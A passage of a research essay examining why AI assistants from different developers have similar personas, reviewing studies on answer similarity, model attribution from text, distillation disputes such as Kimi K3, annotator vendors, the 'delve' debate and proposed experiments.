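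The averages of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models start at almost exactly that level. The two sets of figures cover somewhat different models and questions, but at the lower end of the range, two assistants' answers may be no more alike than two different ideas about the same subject.

Some repetition remains after this correction. In the original study, Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among different-idea pairs, which was between 20% and 32%. But the 61% comes from comparing answers from the same model, so it is better evidence of repetition within a model than of similarity between models.

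If the models were completely interchangeable, the 50 most similar answers would be like a random sample and would come from about 22 of the 25 models. If the models were completely distinct, all 50 would come from one. The actual count of eight is closer to the figure for distinct models. Nobody has worked out the equivalent count for 25 different human writers.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison in a small pilot study, but they didn't use the crowdworkers' submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

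### Comparisons with people

*We're Different, We're the Same* does compare models with people, though on simpler creative tasks. In one, 102 people and seven models from different developers listed unusual uses for objects such as a fork or a pair of trousers. The average distance between two respondents' lists, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity, was 0.738 for people and 0.459 for models. Models were also more alike when the researchers compared only one-word answers (0.708, against 0.850 for people), so sentence structure can't explain the whole gap. The people came from Prolific and might have used chatbots, but that would most likely have made their answers more alike and narrowed the gap.

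In a small test for *Are all LLMs the same?*, the journalist Kayser-Bril (2025) asked chatbots for lists of important dates in world history and counted the events the lists shared, without using embeddings. Two ChatGPT lists shared an average of 18 events in 100, while a ChatGPT list and a Gemini list shared 14. Changing companies therefore made only a modest difference, although the test had no human lists for comparison.

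Instructions can make models' answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased variety on most measures. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea for a topic fell from 48% of the answers that could be classified to about 35%. But the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and variety increased less between models than within one model. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, the strongest request for creativity raised the distance between models from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure.

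So models can give less similar answers than they do by default. But a persona is how an assistant behaves by default, and most users don't ask ChatGPT to play a role such as a startling poet. These studies also measure what models write about more than how they treat the user. Two assistants could use the same metaphor even if one was warm and the other brisk.

### Recognising a model from its text

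If assistants were nearly identical in every respect, nobody could tell which one had written a given answer. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers each from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. It identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The researchers then changed the answers in various ways to find out what gave the models away:

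| What the classifier saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original answer | 97.1% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |

ChatGPT often wrote "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to write "based on the text" and used fewer headings and less bold type. The classifier still did well after another model had reworded the answers, so the models differed in more than stock phrases.

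Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, found the same with eight models. Their classifier was right 81% of the time on the original answers, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It was still right 56% of the time after they paraphrased the text, trimmed the beginning and end, and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation.

By late 2026, some models without special training could identify which company's model had written a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models and asked other models who had written each one, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

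Their explanations described GPT as hedging its claims, pointing out gaps in the evidence and often using aphorisms. They described Claude as fair to opposing views, with a dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini as overusing adjectives and clichés. Some of these differences are in temperament as well as wording, and they appear among the very assistants that people most often call interchangeable.

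The exact version was much harder to identify. Fable 5.2 named the right model for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same company. A company's style therefore seems to last from one release to the next.

Results were also much worse for the other eight developers, whose texts the best detector attributed correctly only 35% of the time. Often it may have named a famous model because it had no information about the right one. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 do seem to resemble Claude. The three strongest detectors attributed at least 89% of these models' texts to Claude and noted the same dry wit, which they had found much less often in texts from earlier Kimi and GLM models.

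Models from different companies may also differ in their values. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave models requests in which two values conflicted. Models from the same company generally favoured the same values, though the pattern was less clear for some values, such as social justice and personal wellbeing.

### How assistants can be both alike and recognisable

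A classifier can identify a model from many small differences that a reader would not notice. Suppose that assistant A shows a certain habit in 60% of its answers and assistant B in 40%. Guessing from that habit alone would be right 60% of the time. With 101 independent habits like this, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. Real habits are not fully independent, so the classifier would need more of them, but a long answer contains hundreds of choices of word and punctuation. A classifier can therefore be 97% accurate even if the assistants seem much the same to a casual reader.

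Similarities between assistants can also hide their differences. Modarres and colleagues built a classifier that was right 66% of the time when it used only embeddings. Accuracy rose to 84% when they first removed what the answers shared, by subtracting the average of all eight models' answers to the same question.

A classifier compares assistants with one another, but a reader is likely to compare them with human writers. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, found that nine recent models all used rare word combinations more often than people did. All nine also more often paired lifeless subjects with verbs meant for living ones, as in a conversation "eating its own tail". The models varied considerably in how far they did this, but someone used to human prose could easily notice what they share before noticing how they differ.

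### What "near-identical persona" can mean

The term "near-identical" best fits the assistants' priorities. Given a choice, models from nine developers mostly favoured being structured, precise and methodical, and avoided being foolish or sycophantic. The term only slightly exaggerates the similarity between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which have a correlation of 0.906. It is too strong for Qwen3 and Trinity Mini, and for how playful or poetic the nine models are.

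Assistants from at least OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are easy to tell apart by their wording. Despite its title, *Same Voice, Different Lab* measured character more than voice. None of these studies systematically compared how assistants from different companies describe themselves, which is also part of a persona.

Sun and colleagues trained two different base models on the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, and a classifier's accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. For pairs of commercial assistants, accuracy was 97% or higher. If their developers' data contained pasted ChatGPT answers, there were too few, or later training changed the models too much, for the assistants to sound the same.

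## Other explanations for the similarity, and how to tell them apart

Assistants may also be alike for reasons other than shared vendors and pasted chatbot answers. Krishna and colleagues, who ranked the traits of nine assistants, call the convergence "quite overdetermined", meaning that it has more causes than are needed to produce it. They write that developers pretrain on similar text, recruit from overlapping pools of annotators and train against similar safety constraints. They also mention "branching factor dynamics", which roughly means that training leaves a model with fewer plausible ways to continue a text. They list these causes in one sentence and don't test any of them.

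Jiang and colleagues write that the exact causes of rival models' similar answers to open-ended questions "remain unclear" because developers keep their training private. They suggest shared data pipelines or contamination from model-written text. OpenAI's GPT models and some of Alibaba's Qwen models tended to resemble other companies' models more than most did. If many developers trained on ChatGPT's answers, that could explain the result for GPT models but not for Qwen. A model can also resemble many others because it gives the most ordinary answers.

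### Common web text

Developers pretrain on much of the same internet text, so their models learn similar associations between words and ideas. This is the simplest explanation for shared content, such as the comparison of time to a river. If it is right, different companies' base models should already be alike, especially on subjects that people tend to write about in the same way.

Shared web text explains the similarity in persona less well. Most people online don't answer questions patiently in numbered lists, and a base model will often continue a question instead of answering it. Krishna and colleagues' test can't easily measure how alike base models are, because these models don't reliably follow instructions to adopt one of two traits. Researchers could instead give several companies' base models the first line of an assistant's reply and compare how they continue it.

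### ChatGPT's answers on the web

People have posted ChatGPT's answers online since late 2022, so a developer that collects web text from after that date may train on ChatGPT's writing by accident. If this explains the similarity, base models trained on newer web text should sound more like ChatGPT than those trained on older text.

One striking sign of such contamination is a model that names the wrong maker. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested 27 models with 77 questions about their identity, and seven gave false answers. The paper also describes earlier cases. Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it, and sent a user to a page for OpenAI's developers. ByteDance's Seed called itself ChatGPT. Google's Bard, when asked in Chinese, said that Baidu had made it, and repeated this in English.

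iFlytek said that Spark had learned from common datasets that included links to OpenAI. By the time Li and colleagues ran their test, Spark named itself correctly every time. A developer can evidently correct the name, but this doesn't necessarily remove other habits that came from the same data.

The problem persisted in newer models. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named another developer. Five named OpenAI, four Anthropic and four DeepSeek, and some named more than one. One model that named OpenAI came from the Allen Institute for AI, which has openly trained its Olmo 3 on answers from OpenAI models. For most of the others, the source of the mistake is unknown.

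Li and colleagues attribute the confusion to hallucination (a model making things up) rather than copying. They compared the models' vocabulary and use of parts of speech on the same questions. Versions of the same model wrote alike, but the confused models wrote differently from one another. This is good evidence that none of the confused models was another company's model under a new name. It doesn't rule out training on some ChatGPT answers, because a model could learn from a few thousand and still write differently overall.

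A wrong name is also weak evidence about where a model's manner came from. Ordinary news articles about ChatGPT could teach a model to associate chatbots with OpenAI, and Chinese articles about Baidu could explain Bard's mistake. If the name came from ChatGPT's answers, those answers could have reached the developer through the web, deliberate distillation or a contractor. The contractor is the least likely route, because a reviewer would probably reject an answer in which the assistant called itself ChatGPT.

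### Deliberate distillation

Some developers may deliberately train on a competitor's answers. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and Anthropic calls this legitimate in a February 2026 post quoted in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). But most leading American developers forbid others to distil their models.

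In the same post, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek and others to a US congressional committee that month, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models.

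The dispute over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is the most relevant to persona. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said Moonshot had made K3 by distilling Anthropic's model Fable. Users had shared a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then found that K3 did so in a significant share of its answers.

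Chinese officials rejected the White House's claim, and Moonshot had not commented (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Some researchers also objected that there was no evidence for the claim (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought distillation was clearly part of the explanation for K3, but nowhere near all of it (thezvi, *On Kimi K3*).

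Anthropic published more detail in September. According to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, Anthropic found that Moonshot had used 5,380 fake accounts to pass Kimi users' requests to Claude and had presented the answers as Kimi's own. One case involved almost 300,000 requests. If Anthropic is right, Kimi sometimes sounded like Claude because Claude was writing the replies. Anthropic said Moonshot later trained Kimi on the answers as well. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation that month. China's commerce ministry had earlier said that such charges had no factual or legal basis.

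Distillation should make a model resemble one particular competitor, including its peculiarities, and the resemblance should begin with the first version trained on that competitor's answers. Kimi K3 fits this pattern well. The strongest detectors in Desai and colleagues' study misclassified most of its texts as Claude's, but detected less of Claude's dry wit in earlier Kimi models.

However, the alleged campaigns mostly targeted skills. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges targeted coding and the coordination of AI agents, and Moonshot's 3.4 million included reasoning, coding and data analysis. Training on Claude's explanations of code could still pass on some of its manner. But the accusations don't involve OpenAI and Anthropic copying each other, and their models had the most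 similar trait rankings. Distillation is therefore a poor explanation for Claude's resemblance to GPT, though it is a good one for Kimi's resemblance to Claude.

### AI feedback and written principles

A developer can use a language model instead of people to judge answers, often giving it a constitution, which is a written list of principles to apply. Developers that used the same judge could end up with similar assistants even if they had no annotators in common. Similar constitutions could have a similar but weaker effect.

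Anthropic says that in some of its 150,000 exchanges with Claude, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, in a form suitable for training a reward model. A model trained with such a reward model would learn to write answers that Claude approves of, even if its training data contained none of Claude's sentences.

AI judges may also ignore differences in people's tastes. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended questions, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models and AI judges matched the human ratings less well when people disagreed. If 13 of 25 people prefer a plain answer and 12 prefer a playful one, a judge that always chooses the plain answer ignores the preference of almost half of them. This would make rival assistants alike only if their judges favored the same kinds of answers, which Jiang and colleagues' results don't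 establish.

Krishna and colleagues took their method from *Open Character Training*, earlier work on using constitutions to shape an assistant's persona. If constitutions are a major cause of the similarity, changing the constitution while keeping the same annotators should change the persona.

### Developers with the same goals

Developers compete for many of the same customers and want to avoid many of the same scandals, so they may choose similar personas without sharing any data. Krishna and colleagues call the result a "tacit consensus".

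This would make assistants most alike in the traits that matter commercially or for safety, and leave them freer to differ in others. The trait rankings broadly fit this pattern, as the nine models differed far less on "precise" and "sycophantic" than on "poetic" or "playful".

A shared workforce should mostly affect habits that the guidelines leave open, such as favourite words and punctuation. But the leading companies' assistants are easy to tell apart by their wording, which is evidence against a strong effect, though assistants can share some verbal habits and still differ in many others.

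OpenAI's move from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is further evidence that developers can change a persona. The newer model was more patient and much less poetic. "Structured" rose from ninth place to first and "conservative" rose 61 places, while "enthusiastic" fell 47 and "nostalgic" fell 52. Krishna and colleagues think the two models very probably share a base model. If so, the main cause of the change must be later training rather than the original web text. OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o was too sycophantic, so a deliberate decision explains much of the change.

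The timing makes a vendor effect possible, however. OpenAI had left Scale for Surge by July 2025, a month before GPT-5 came out, and Anthropic was also a Surge customer. The later GPT-5.1 was more like Claude Haiku 4.5 than like GPT-4o. But users already found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o, and a month is a short time for new contractors to reshape a model. OpenAI also said it wanted the drop in flattery. OpenAI's goals are therefore the better explanation, though the new vendor may have contributed to GPT-5.1.

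### The word "delve"

The best-known argument that annotators pass their own language to chatbots is about the word "delve", which ChatGPT used unusually often. In *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, the Guardian journalist Hern (2024) linked this to workers in English-speaking Africa. As Willison (2024) summarises the theory, companies hired annotators in countries such as Nigeria, and the annotators' English influenced the models. According to the passage quoted by Elezea (2024), "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in English from England or the United States.

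*Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (ayjay, 2025) quotes an essay with a different explanation, that models picked up the Nigerian usage from web text. Both explanations assume that Nigerians use "delve" more, but only Hern's involves annotators.

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) studied 21 words that ChatGPT overused, including "delve". In abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical research, "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. The researchers found that the 21 words were far more common in ChatGPT's writing than in Wikipedia, news text or scientific abstracts. Web text is therefore an unlikely explanation for the overuse, although OpenAI doesn't publish its training data.

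They also searched the International Corpus of English, which has collections from many countries, and found no variety of English in which the words were especially common. This is only weak evidence against Hern's theory, because most of the collections contain about a million words, too few to measure the frequency of a word that people use only a few times per million.

Juzek and Ward then measured how predictable two versions of Llama 2 found human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten ones. Lower numbers mean that the text surprised the model less:

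| Abstracts | Llama 2 base model | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | 1.633 | 0.886 |

ChatGPT's abstracts were slightly less predictable than the human ones to the base Llama 2 model, and clearly more predictable to Llama 2-Chat. This is rare evidence that post-training brought Meta's model closer to another company's. But any feature of ChatGPT's writing could have produced the result, and it can't show whether annotators, model-written data or shared goals were responsible.

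### Did annotators prefer these words?

In an experiment for the same paper, 201 people from India compared abstracts that contained some of the 21 words with abstracts that didn't. They showed no significant preference overall, but they disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with chatbots.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, improved on this design. They had the base and finished versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 abstracts. The finished model used "underscore" about 29 times as often as the base model, and "nuanced" about 84 times as often. Of 32 words that earlier studies had identified as overused, 28 were more frequent in the finished model's text.

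They then recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to choose between two abstracts of similar length and content. One abstract in each pair contained more of the words the finished model favoured. After the researchers excluded nearly half the participants for careless or incomplete work, 4,039 choices remained. Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant preference.

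The result supports the idea that annotators' tastes can affect a model's vocabulary, but not the theory about African English, because the study had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, where people might have had the same preference. The researchers had also removed every abstract that contained "delve", so the experiment couldn't test that word.

A preference of 52.4% also seems too small to explain such large increases by itself. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.096. If the penalty β is 0.2, ideal training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.096/0.2), or about 1.6. The 29-fold increase for "underscore" would need a β of about 0.03. The comparison is rough, because the preference is between whole answers and the increase is for a single word, but it suggests that training would have to exaggerate the preference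 strongly.

"Nuanced" fits even less well. It showed the largest increase in the finished model, yet participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words only 46.6% of the time when that abstract contained "nuanced". As with "delve", they may have learned to distrust the word.

Juzek and Ward suggest other reasons why annotators might prefer such words. Annotators tend to be young, and most of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Annotators in a hurry might also treat an impressive word as a sign of quality. The experiment may have underestimated this effect, because the researchers removed many of the people who worked too fast or missed the attention checks.

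### Before and after a vendor left Nigeria

Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, tested Hern's theory by comparing Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, with Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. Between the two releases, in March 2024, the vendor Scale cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan from its Remotasks platform. If Nigerian workers had helped to train only Llama 2, Llama 2-Chat should sound more Nigerian than Llama 3.1.

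Chooi generated text with the base and finished versions of both models, then counted bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring words. The study compared these counts with collections of Nigerian and American English, using the Jensen-Shannon distance:

JSD(P, Q) = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)), where M = (P + Q)/2

P and Q are the shares of each word pair in the two collections. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the collections have no pairs in common.

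| Model | Distance from American English | Distance from Nigerian English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.7062 | 0.6913 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, finished | 0.7128 | 0.6946 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.7064 | 0.6915 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, finished | 0.7224 | 0.7091 | 0.0133 |

A larger difference means a model is relatively closer to Nigerian English. The two base models had the same difference. Post-training raised it by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and lowered it by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1, as the theory predicts.

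The changes are small, however, and Llama 2-Chat moved away from both Nigerian and American English, though its distance from American English grew more. The Nigerian and American collections may also contain different kinds of writing, so the comparison might partly measure genre.

Chooi's strongest example is contractions. Llama 2-Chat favoured "it is" and "is not", which are also more common in the Nigerian collection, while the finished Llama 3.1 favoured "it's". Chooi argues that if post-training generally made models formal, both would have avoided contractions. But Meta could have asked for a more relaxed tone in the newer model, whoever the annotators were.

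The evidence on "delve" is weaker still. In samples of similar size, word pairs containing it appeared seven times in Llama 2-Chat's text and 12 times in the finished Llama 3.1's. Chooi points out that the rate rose more from base model to finished model in Llama 2, about eightfold against sixfold. But the base models had only one and two such pairs, so a single extra occurrence would change the ratios substantially. The newer model, which came after Nigerian workers had lost access, also used the word at least as often as the older one, whereas Hern's theory suggests it would use it less.

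The study also assumes that Meta used Scale for Llama 2. Chooi considers this very likely and cites Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale, but the purchase came two years after Llama 2's release. Meta's paper on Llama 2 mentions outside vendors without naming them.

Chooi suggests a further check. Remotasks left Kenya but not the Philippines, so if losing the Kenyan workers changed Meta's models, the newer model should have moved away from Kenyan English but not from Philippine English. A general change in Meta's preferred tone would be less likely to produce that difference.

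### Experiments that would separate the causes

A developer could test the causes directly by training copies of one base model and changing one thing at a time:

| What differs between the copies | What stays the same | Cause that a difference in persona would support |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Guidelines, prompts and amount of data | The workforce |
| The guidelines | Vendor, prompts and amount of data | The developer's goals |
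| Human-written or ChatGPT-written demonstrations | Prompts, length and amount of data | Chatbot-written data |
| The AI judge or its constitution | Human data and answers to judge | AI feedback |
| Web text from before or after ChatGPT's release | Post-training and amount of text | Transcripts on the web |

The last test would need two base models, because the versions differ in pretraining. Each version should be trained several times, since two runs on the same data can give slightly different models.

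The first two tests are most informative together. Suppose a developer hires two vendors and gives each the same two sets of guidelines, which produces four assistants. If the two assistants from each vendor are alike despite their different guidelines, the workforce matters more. If the two trained under each set of guidelines are alike despite their different vendors, the guidelines matter more. Chooi proposes a related experiment, in which identical base models receive the same demonstrations but feedback from annotators in different English-speaking countries.

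Sun and colleagues have done part of the test of demonstrations. They trained two base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, and the models became hard to tell apart. Shared chatbot-written data can therefore make models' wording alike, at least when it makes up the whole training set. They didn't train the same models on a matching set of human answers, which might have had a similar effect. A fuller test could do that, and could also use training sets with 1%, 10% and 35% ChatGPT answers to find out how many it takes to change a persona.

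Outsiders can't run these tests on commercial assistants, but they can study what happens when a developer changes vendors. Meta stopped working with Mercor in spring 2026, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google apparently continued. If Mercor's contractors make assistants more alike, Meta's later models should become less similar to those of the other three companies.

For example, suppose Meta's average trait correlation with the other three falls from 0.78 to 0.72, while the average among those three falls from 0.82 to 0.81. The general trend would account for 0.01 of Meta's drop, leaving 0.05 that might be due to the vendor. Even then, Meta may have changed its guidelines or moved the work to Surge, which the others also use. Many such vendor changes, at different developers and in different years, would be much stronger evidence than one.

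If several causes are each enough to produce the similarity, removing one may have little visible effect. A developer could dismiss every contractor and still get the same persona, because its AI judge had already learned their preferences. A better test is to start with a base model trained on text from before ChatGPT and add the possible causes one at a time.
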